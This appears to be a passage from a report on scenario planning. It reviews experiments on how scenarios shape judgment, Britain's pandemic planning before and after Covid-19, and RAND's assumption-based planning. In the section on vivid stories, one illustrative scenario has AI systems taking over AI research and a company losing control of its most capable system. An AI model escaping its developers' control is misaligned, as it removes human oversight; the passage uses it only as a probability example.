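The cases of Beta Co., CBC and Alpha-a can't show how much the scenarios mattered, and researchers have run few experiments that could. In the doctoral thesis *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) searched for studies that measured how scenario exercises affect people's thinking and found 16 publications, two of them mainly qualitative. The participants were students in about half of the studies.

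### Transport experts in the United States

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts in day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The experts it invited were typically heads of transport and consulting firms, executives from large companies and government planners.

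1. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were in that advice.
2. The researchers sent each expert one scenario to read. They assigned the scenarios at random within each type of employer, so that every scenario had a similar mix of people.
3. In the morning, the experts who shared a scenario met to discuss it, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. They then filled in the questionnaire again.
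4. In the afternoon, everybody watched videos of all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and looked for investments that would be useful in most futures. They then filled in the questionnaire for the last time.

Between the first and last questionnaires, the experts at the state department changed 189 of 343 judgments (55%), and those at the port changed 198 of 285 (69.5%). These counts include changes in confidence as well as in the advice itself. The workshops may not have caused all of these changes, because some people will answer the same question differently a few days later anyway. The researchers had no control group to measure this, because the agencies wanted to use every expert's advice. The port's questionnaire also had seven levels of confidence, compared with four at the state department, so it would have picked up more of these small changes.

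Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it went from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. At the state department, the experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments before and after, but they opposed the investment in 27% of their final judgments, up from 20%.

The morning session provides better evidence that the scenarios mattered, because the researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random. When experts at the port changed their judgment of an investment that looked useful in their scenario, the change was favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that looked wasteful, the change was unfavourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all investments. Random slips wouldn't line up with the scenarios like this. The effect may be smaller than it looks, though, since the same experts had voted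 on which investments counted as useful.

The port's experts changed 71% of all their judgments after one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

At the federal agency, 27 experts advised on 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. For each type they chose among four approaches. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to fund that type of infrastructure without naming projects.

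| Approach | Share of recommendations before | Share after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Slightly flexible | 15% | 15% |
| Fairly flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible: money for the type as a whole | 7% | 11% |

Half of the recommendations were still for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American roads and bridges were in too poor a state to wait. The questionnaire also described how flexible each approach was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. And because the 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, they are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. Still, this is the clearest sign from the three workshops that scenarios can make planners less willing to commit to one expected future. The labour ministry that signs a three-year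 training contract with an option to extend is making the same kind of flexible choice.

### Overconfidence

Most people are too sure of their forecasts. If you ask them for a range that has a 90% chance of containing next year's sales, the true figure falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Advocates of scenario planning expect it to reduce this overconfidence, but two early experiments had opposite results.

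Schoemaker published the first of these experiments in 1993, in *Multiple scenario development*. Business students chose issues that mattered to them, such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and gave a best estimate and a range for each. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggests they became less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Students who read one or more short scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that read none.

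Phadnis and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, so Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges anyway after thinking about the question for longer. Schoemaker's students also knew more about the subjects they were forecasting. Crawford adds that Schoemaker's students had a week to write scenarios about the next one to five years, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek's spent less than 45 minutes reading about the next 10 to 50 years.

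The two experiments also measured different things, since a range isn't the same as a feeling of confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek asked for ranges too. According to Crawford, students who read one scenario gave narrower ranges, while students who read both a high and a low scenario gave wider ones, even though they also felt more confident. Those responses are inconsistent, but the ranges matter more to a planner because they help determine how large a reserve to keep.

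The findings on ranges also conflict. By Crawford's account, Schoemaker's students widened their ranges after a single scenario but narrowed them after writing one extremely high and one extremely low story. Schoemaker attributed the narrowing to the extreme stories being hard to believe. If he is right, people who dismiss an extreme scenario may become more confident in what they already thought.

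*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes a 1987 study by Schnaars and Topol in which scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. That finding and the transport experts' unchanged confidence make it hard to recommend scenario planning as a way to reduce overconfidence.

### How a vivid story raises its own likelihood

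People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. A good scenario is easy to picture, so reading or writing one can make its events seem more probable, even though it provides no new information about the odds.

Adding detail to a scenario makes this worse, because each extra step can only lower the probability of the whole story but may make it more coherent and feel more likely. Suppose a scenario has AI systems taking over AI research, governments failing to respond, and a company then losing control of its most capable system. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a one in eight chance. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Schoemaker's students made a related mistake when they gave a higher probability to an event with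 several causes than to the same event with one.

Scenarios also affect experts' judgment. In a 2005 book that Crawford reviews, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts how likely a country's situation was to get much better or much worse, before and after they worked through scenarios. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to the extreme outcomes, and specialists raised theirs more than professionals without the same expertise. In another of his studies, experts considered how past events might have turned out differently. The probabilities they gave the separate alternatives added up to more than the probability they gave the whole set.

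Schoemaker saw a use for this. Overconfident people pay too little attention to unlikely outcomes, and a vivid story exaggerates one of them, so the two errors may partly cancel out. A vivid story could well help a group that has never taken a tail risk seriously. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on that risk, because nobody knows whether the group has corrected its estimate or overshot. An organisation that needs probabilities should ask for them before the workshop, and a reader of *AI 2027*, a single detailed story, would do well to write down an estimate before starting.

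Seeing several scenarios may counter the effect. In a 2013 experiment that Crawford reviews, Önkal and colleagues found that a single scenario was more believable than several that pointed in different directions, and Schoemaker reported that writing opposing stories made each of them less convincing. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than 100%, so in principle someone who sees all four can tell that they can't each have a 40% chance. But Tetlock's experts considered both good and bad futures and still raised their estimates of the extremes, so seeing several scenarios isn't enough. Asking people to estimate all the probabilities together and add them up would help.

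Goodwin and colleagues found another way that using several scenarios can fail. They gave 68 business students in Turkey charts of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand and decide how many of each to make. A third of the students saw only the charts. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, either mildly or strongly worded.

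The researchers had generated the charts as random variation around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, and students with scenarios by 23 or 24. Ordinary forecasting software missed by 11. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions, and nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, underestimated how much demand could vary.

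Goodwin and colleagues think the students with scenarios paid most attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If last week's demand was high, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and the students discounted the pessimistic one. A minister who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario the week after an impressive new model comes out could easily do the same.

However, the experiment was rather unfair to scenarios. Demand never really changed, so the stories could only distract. Scenario planning is meant for cases where the future may not resemble the past, and in those cases the average of the last 20 weeks would be a poor guide.

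### Choosing among options

Planners can make sensible choices despite poor estimates, and experiments on choices have had more favorable results for scenarios than experiments on estimates. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. For example, people may judge a plan differently if it is described as losing 400 of 600 jobs rather than saving 200. Scenario planning reduced this bias and led to better decisions than traditional strategic planning tools.

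According to Crawford, Meissner and Wulf also tested a shortened version of the scenario process, which may have reduced the bias no more than doing no planning exercise. This is a warning to organisations that write the stories and skip the rest. The finding about better decisions is weaker than it sounds because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions. They may have rated them highly just because they had spent a day on a demanding exercise.

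*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) used people's choices as evidence. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals to meet and a lot of uncertainty. They all used software to explore a large set of options. The software presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the full range of uncertainties. Most of the difference seems to have come from the scenario group paying more attention to worst cases. This is the best experimental evidence that scenarios make people take tail risks seriously, and it doesn't rely on self-ratings.

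One limit of the experiment is that its software already contained the worst cases, so the participants didn't have to think of them. Another is that robust strategies usually give up some performance in the most likely future, and whether that is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody agrees on. The experiment also did not settle its planners' original hypothesis. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' description of the project, proposed that scenarios help people design additional options and ones that can adapt, which is harder than choosing a better option from a long list.

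Where the scenarios come from also matters. People write them in workshops, but in robust decision-making an algorithm can find them in the results of model runs. In this process, called scenario discovery, each set of conditions in which a policy misses its goals becomes a scenario. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied how people react to scenarios produced this way.

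Parker and colleagues' two experiments dealt with a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a training programme runs out of money whenever staff costs and building costs add up to more than £10 million. A rule about the sum of the two costs is shorter and describes these failures more accurately than a rule with a separate limit for each. Participants liked combined rules like this, but mainly when the quantities combined were similar. A rule that added staff costs to the unemployment rate, for example, would presumably confuse people.

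They also interviewed experts, who found the written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for setting the scope of a problem. The experts thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making a choice. An organisation with enough money could use both, in that order. But these are preferences, and people may prefer a presentation that doesn't improve their decisions. (Lempert, who worked on both this study and the fisheries experiment, also helped to develop robust decision-making.)

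### Giving up a strategy that worked

Abandoning a strategy that has succeeded for years is harder than choosing one for an imaginary fishery. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, recreated this problem in the laboratory with a multi-round business game in which players had to change strategy at some point to succeed. Players who also did a scenario exercise, imagining different futures for their industry, were more likely to switch to the winning strategy.

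The exercise worked by making players more likely to believe in a new strategy, and those who believed in one were more likely to switch. This fits the case of Beta Co., whose managers never found an alternative they trusted. It suggests that workshops should spend less time on how bad the future could be and more on what the organisation would do instead. But belief is hard to assign at random, so its role is less certain than the exercise's effect on switching.

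The exercise helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy. This is discouraging because successful organisations have the most reason to persist and often have the most to lose when conditions change.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether scenarios help people revise their plans. One weakness is that switching was always the right choice. In real life some old strategies still work, and an exercise that makes people more willing to believe in new ones could lead them to drop a good plan too early. A game in which some players should switch and others should stay would show whether scenarios help people tell the difference. The players also didn't have to lay off staff or write down a factory when they switched.

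A case from NASA, the American space agency, shows how past success can be an obstacle outside the laboratory. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises González and Heracleous's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners.

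Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and assumed the centre would stay dominant. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which were about destinations in space. Discussion of the integrator idea still continued, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry and appointed a chief technologist. González and Heracleous credit the scenarios with starting this change. They may be right, but the centre would probably have had to move in that direction anyway, because private companies did begin to fly astronauts.

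### Workshops with an AI assistant

Language models can draft scenarios quickly, which could make the method practical for organisations that can't spare ten weeks. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour workshops at three Taiwanese companies. Ten managers at one company used whiteboards and sticky notes. At the other two, 22 managers used a tool built on Google's Gemini model to help organise their brainstorming and write the scenarios.

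The managers with the AI tool rated their workshop a better use of time, at 4.41 on average compared with 3.40. They also listed more driving forces (25.5 per company compared with 14) and more strategic options (12.5 compared with 7). All three companies ended up with three scenarios.

The comparison can't separate the tool's effect from differences between the companies, because only one company went without it, and that company may have had quieter managers. Neither difference in list length is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Longer lists aren't necessarily better, as the British SWOT lists showed. Wu also reports that the AI tool improved decisions, more so in companies that were good at both running their existing business and exploring new ones. But this measure came from a questionnaire that the managers filled in after the workshop.

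After scenario planning, Wu's managers described their decision-making as more intuitive and less rational. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, had also found that people in four companies described themselves as more intuitive afterward. In Wu's traditional workshop, the average score for rational decision-making fell from 3.82 to 2.89, but with the AI tool it fell only from 3.79 to 3.51. Wu thinks the tool's structure helped to preserve analytical habits.

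Becoming more intuitive may not be an improvement. Intuition comes largely from experience, and nobody has experience of transformative AI. Managers who rely more on intuition may be quicker to accept an unfamiliar future, or to dismiss one that doesn't feel right.

Better evidence on AI-assisted scenarios may take a while. Chermack and colleagues, who edited a management journal's special issue on scenario planning, say several of the papers they received about AI did not get through review. The obvious next experiment would randomly assign managers within the same company to a workshop with or without AI, then have outsiders judge the strategies without knowing which ones were made with AI.

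### Students and one-day workshops

Students differ from managers in more than experience. In Crawford's review, every study that found no effect on some measure had used professionals, or a mixture of professionals and students. Tetlock's specialists, on the other hand, were more prone to error than his generalists. In the reviewed studies, students nearly always worked in a laboratory, many for a day or less, while professionals mostly worked in their own organisations, often for about three months, so any gap between the two groups could come from age, expertise, setting or time spent.

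Laboratory volunteers do not have the reasons to walk out that Alpha-a's directors had. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that even the transport experts were not accountable for their advice.

Nearly all the studies in Crawford's review measured what individuals thought, though boards or committees usually make the decisions. *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022) reviewed 21 studies of whether scenario planning works and found it unclear how changes in individuals turn into changes in a group. Most of the changes it found in how people think were small to medium. In two of the studies, people who received ready-made scenarios rejected some or all of them, which could be a problem for governments that publish scenarios for others to plan with.

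The published record probably also makes scenario planning look more effective than it is. Every publication in Crawford's review reported some effect on decisions, and Thomas Chermack, a leading advocate of scenario planning, was an author of all six articles that used quasi-experiments. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed 137 articles and found the evidence on outcomes insufficient, with much of it coming from practitioners' accounts of their own work. There were too few large studies to combine the results statistically.

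A one-day workshop is also too short to show whether a new judgment lasts or whether the agency's budget changes. The transport experts filled in their last questionnaire on the day of the workshop, and Phadnis and colleagues list the duration of the effect among the questions for future research. Writing scenarios may not change what a company does. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Wade and others of the climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail about how the scenarios had influenced their strategy, and only some could point to a real change in their investments, business model or risk management.

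## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

Unlike most of those Australian companies, the British government had done a lot to prepare for its main pandemic scenario. Every national risk assessment from 2005 to 2019 described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country, and officials wrote a strategy, ran exercises and set up committees. When a different pandemic, Covid-19, arrived in 2020, they abandoned the strategy almost at once.

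Heather Hallett, a retired judge, led the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had legal powers to obtain documents and sworn evidence. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) covers planning before the pandemic and draws on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses. Much of this evidence dates from before anybody knew the outcome, so it is a good record of what planners expected and did. Hallett's conclusions about what better planning would have achieved are judgments made with hindsight.

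### The reasonable worst-case scenario

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, kept a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit Britain. It grouped similar risks and described one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group, meaning a challenging but plausible version of the event. Each scenario had to have representative consequences and be likely enough to include, which in 2019 meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. National and local bodies used the scenarios for planning.

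A single scenario is easier to plan with than four contrasting ones. A hospital, for example, can work out how many beds it would need for a stated number of patients. But Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, had already reported unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

For infectious diseases the risk assessments contained two scenarios.

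| Risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |

By June 2023, officials had counted more than 225,000 British deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times the 2019 planning estimate for an emerging disease.

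The two columns also rest on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza scenario left out their effect because officials thought it too hard to predict. The 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing, in which health workers find the people a patient has met, would control the outbreak, so its low death toll partly reflected that assumption. Neither scenario covered a new disease that basic tracing could not control but stronger measures could slow.

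The figures for an emerging disease in the risk assessments came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that an outbreak on that scale was probable, but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. Faced with this deep uncertainty, the assessors left larger outbreaks out of the risk assessments.

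### The 2011 influenza strategy

Britain had only one strategy for a pandemic, which the Department of Health published in 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths.

The planners had taken a tail risk seriously, and their estimate of its size was reasonable. Hallett gives a death rate for Covid-19 of between 0.67% and 1.18% of people infected. At those rates, the virus would have killed roughly 360,000 to 630,000 people if it had infected 80% of the population unchecked.

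Planners misjudged what could be done about a pandemic. The strategy stated that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or on its arrival in Britain. Planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible, and would rely mainly on voluntary compliance with its advice. The strategy described measures to reduce the spread as unlikely to do much, and did not mention suppression, which means reducing transmission enough to make cases fall.

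Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had a reason to blame his predecessors' thinking. But Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary before him, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, because he thought it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

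The strategy did call for plans that suited a wide range of scenarios besides the worst case, and said that officials could adapt them for a disease such as SARS. People in the system summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". That was a load-bearing assumption, and no exercise tested it on a non-influenza disease at pandemic scale. No one updated the strategy after 2011. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes.

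### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants considered using hotels for isolation and discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before.

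In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, local services and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Because the scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, nobody could practise stopping the virus early on. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) set out 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. It also found that organisations were planning separately from one another and did not understand what a pandemic affecting half the population would do.

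The two exercises led to very different to-do lists.

| What the exercise called for | Exercise | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| A test for MERS, with a plan to scale it up | Alice | No preparations to expand laboratory capacity quickly |
| A briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak | Alice | Not completed |
| A comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation | Alice | Not completed |
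| Changes to the law to help in a severe pandemic | Cygnus | Draft bill ready |
| More capacity to manage large numbers of deaths | Cygnus | Some work done |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Cygnus | Planning unfinished |

The report on Exercise Alice listed 12 actions, but the health department, which had commissioned the exercise, never assigned them to anyone. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which has since replaced Public Health England, could not give a full account of them. UKHSA (2023) said that some of the actions were outside its predecessor's remit, but that the predecessor had published guidance on MERS.

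The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* maintains that the government accepted all 22 recommendations from the exercise and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". Hallett cites a progress table from June 2020 in which 14 of the 22 were incomplete. Both can be true, because officials can take an action forward without finishing it, but the government's wording suggests more progress than the table shows.

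Ministers had also seen some of the gaps, and at a meeting in February 2017 they agreed that planners should describe various kinds of pandemic in detail and look at more radical ways to control transmission. They also wanted officials to consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would help. The work plan that officials drew up in April included none of this. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which ran the programme, concentrated on coping with a pandemic, through work on deaths, staff absence, social care and the draft bill. The exercise therefore mostly changed plans for the future that planners already expected.

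Few outsiders knew enough to object. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not see the Cygnus report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court over it, and did not hear of Alice until 2022.

### Whether the planners could have known

Several government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious diseases, called one a "reasonable bet" before 2020. There may even have been a precedent, as researchers are unsure whether the "Russian flu" of the 1890s, which killed about 132,000 people in Britain, was influenza or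 a coronavirus.

The planners' decision to focus on influenza is easier to defend than the phrase "wrong pandemic" in Hallett's summary suggests. Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. She also accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. She criticises the planners for focusing on influenza to the exclusion of everything else. This seems right, because officials had already listed a severe coronavirus and a pandemic as separate risks, and it would not have taken much imagination to combine them.

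Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave a more practical defence. She said her unit did not have the capacity to prepare several scenarios for each risk, and that Britain relied on adapting its capabilities as events unfolded. Writing several scenarios does take staff time, though the government has since done it for AI. But a country can only adapt capabilities it already has. Britain had contact tracers and laboratories for a few hundred cases and had to build a mass testing and tracing system from scratch.

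Hallett found three other flaws in the risk assessments. The assessments paid too little attention to vulnerable people, to whether the country had the means to respond, and to how one emergency sets off another, including through damage from the response itself. The Treasury had no economic plan for a lockdown, and officials later attributed part of a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020 to the lockdown.

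The worst case also seems to have influenced decisions once the pandemic began. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports evidence from Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, who thought the government was slow to act in the early days because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was. The scenario's designers had tried to avoid this kind of anchoring by insisting that the scenario wasn't a prediction.

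### What the influenza plans were good for

Some of the preparation was useful. The government began 2020 with a draft emergency bill, some plans for managing deaths, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, said the country never ran out of the equipment nationally. Some places did run short, though, and Hancock described difficulties distributing the stock quickly.

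Hallett also praised the strategy's aims of weighing health against the effects on society and the economy, and of keeping the response in proportion to the danger. But the strategy gave ministers little help in achieving them, because it did not set out what they might do in pandemics of different severity or what each measure would cost.

### Money, politics and method

A simpler explanation for the failures is that Britain gave pandemics too little money and attention. From 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused all but a few essential activities. The Readiness Board did not meet for a year, and similar work stopped in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Hospitals were already close to full every winter, and better scenarios alone would not have added beds.

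Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit, probably gets too much of the blame for delays to the pandemic preparedness programme. Officials had complained in August 2017 that the health department was short of resources for the programme. In April 2018 ministers were planning another year of work on it, although it was supposed to be complete early that year. Hallett concluded that it would have been late anyway. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Both were Cabinet Office ministers at the time and so had an interest in thinking so, but according to other evidence to the Inquiry, Yellowhammer also led to bigger stockpiles of medicines and a better understanding of supply chains.

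Money and politics explain why much of the Cygnus work was unfinished, but not why it never included mass testing and contact tracing. Implementing all 22 lessons would have left Britain better able to care for the sick and bury the dead, but it would not have provided a way to slow the virus.

The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries carried out quarantine, but paused the work in 2016 to reduce its workload. The risk assessment method probably influenced the choice of what to pause, because officials would have seen an assessment that put deaths at about 200 from emerging diseases and 750,000 from influenza.

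Exercise Alice also weakens any claim that a second scenario would have been enough. It covered the right family of viruses and identified several of the right gaps, but the department still didn't finish the work. South Korea did expand its laboratory network and isolation beds, but it had just been through a real MERS outbreak, which may persuade a government more than any exercise can.

### Pegasus and the plans since Covid-19

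Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and consider how to prevent each emergency. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given much the same advice in 2021, and the 2022 risk assessment added more general pandemic scenarios. The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations but kept the system in which one department leads on each risk, which she had wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies. It said it now updates the risk assessment several times a year, and that new plans for catastrophic risks include trigger points for when a risk might become catastrophic.

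Exercise Pegasus, in September and October 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), it involved a new enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days of play covered emergence, containment and mitigation. It clearly improved on Cygnus because participants had to respond to a disease other than influenza and begin before it was widespread.

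Pegasus still used a single disease. Ministers said its lessons would apply to a range of diseases and ways of spreading, much as officials used to say about influenza. That may be true this time, but a second exercise with a different disease would be a better test. A smaller rehearsal had also revealed familiar problems. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 local resilience forums mentioned inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

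Early findings from Pegasus informed the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. Pharmacy Business reports that £1 billion of investment supports it and that the UK Health Security Agency will build a contact-tracing system in advance. The UK lacked these capabilities in 2020. The department says in its *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)* that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes separate response plans for different routes of transmission, beginning with diseases that spread through the air.

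The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the three exercise days. Hallett had asked for reports within three months of the end of an exercise. The government can point out that it scheduled a fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for the summer of 2026, but local planners have still had to wait.

The reasonable worst case is also still in use. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first risk assessment, which covers seven categories of hazard. Xinhua's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026) reports that in one of the assessment's worst cases a new strain of influenza makes more than half the population ill, and in another the Asian tiger mosquito settles in London and brings dengue. Like its predecessors, the agency stresses that these are not predictions.

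For any severe and poorly understood risk, planners should vary their assumptions about the response as well as the size of the disaster, because a plan for coping with a disaster may leave out the tools for preventing it. Anyone who runs an exercise, including an AI crisis simulation, should decide beforehand who has to act on the lessons and by when.

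## Assumption-based planning in the US Army

British pandemic planners relied for years on the assumption "ready for flu, ready for anything" without testing it. Assumption-based planning is a way to find such assumptions in an existing plan while there is still time to address them. RAND researchers began developing it in 1987 while helping the US Army with an exercise called Army 21.

In Army 21, planners tried to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. They extrapolated trends to describe the most likely world and planned for it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* that this is sound only if the most likely world has a good chance of happening, say 50% or more. During the Cold War it often did, because planners could count on the Soviet Union being the main enemy for another 10 to 20 years. When Soviet power collapsed, even short-range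 plans could no longer rely on that assumption, and the Army wanted to use assumption-based planning for those too.

Davis (2012), who worked on a similar RAND method, argues against planning only for what seems likely. People consider events like the fall of the Shah of Iran, the break-up of the Soviet Union and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait improbable beforehand. But at least one shock from a long list of such events will very probably happen. For example, if ten independent shocks each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%.

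### The five steps

For Army 21, the RAND team examined a September 1990 draft that set out how the Army wanted to fight over the following 15 years. One of its assumptions, that American long-range weapons would work well in battle, illustrates the method.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. The team read the draft and its supporting documents, interviewed the draft's writers, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. The writers had stated 15 of these, and the other eight were implicit. One implicit assumption was that long-range weapons would be effective. To show that the draft depended on it, the team had to point out how much of the plan relied on these weapons and that nobody had discussed what to do if they failed.

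The second step is to identify the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The Army also expected to fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent a lot of money preparing for it. But this assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone. The assumption about long-range weapons was load-bearing, because the plan would be in serious trouble without them.

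An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. To find such events, the team asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should be doing. The questions showed which changes they thought were possible and would matter. Asking whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons technology, for example, would show that someone thought such breakthroughs were among them. The team examined four vulnerable assumptions further, including the one about long-range weapons.

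In the third step, planners choose signposts. At a three-day workshop, military participants identified some for long-range weapons, such as a foreign demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. Turning a demonstration into a weapon in service takes a roughly predictable time, so the Army would know about how long it had. The failure of American weapons in a war would be an even clearer sign, but it would come too late.

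Good signposts were harder to find for the assumption that the US Army would remain a main keeper of global stability. Even if the United Nations settled several conflicts, that would not prove it had taken over the role, and workshop participants could not name any single event that would.

The fourth step is to choose shaping actions, which help an assumption hold. For long-range weapons, the main one was to spend enough on research to stay ahead of anyone trying to counter them. Dewar and colleagues admit that this is fairly obvious, but the Army learned from it which part of its research budget its doctrine depended on.

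The fifth step is to choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. Planners imagine that it has failed, work out how they would reorganise, and identify which changes would have to start now. For example, the Army might hedge against the failure of long-range weapons by continuing to train some units to fight without them. The workshop participants redesigned the whole Army for the world in which it no longer kept global order, with a combat force of only three to five divisions and a large reserve for work at home. They preferred this world to their own, so they also proposed actions to bring it about.

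In his 2002 textbook *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses an unreliable car to explain the difference between the last two steps. Taking the car to a garage before an important dinner is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge.

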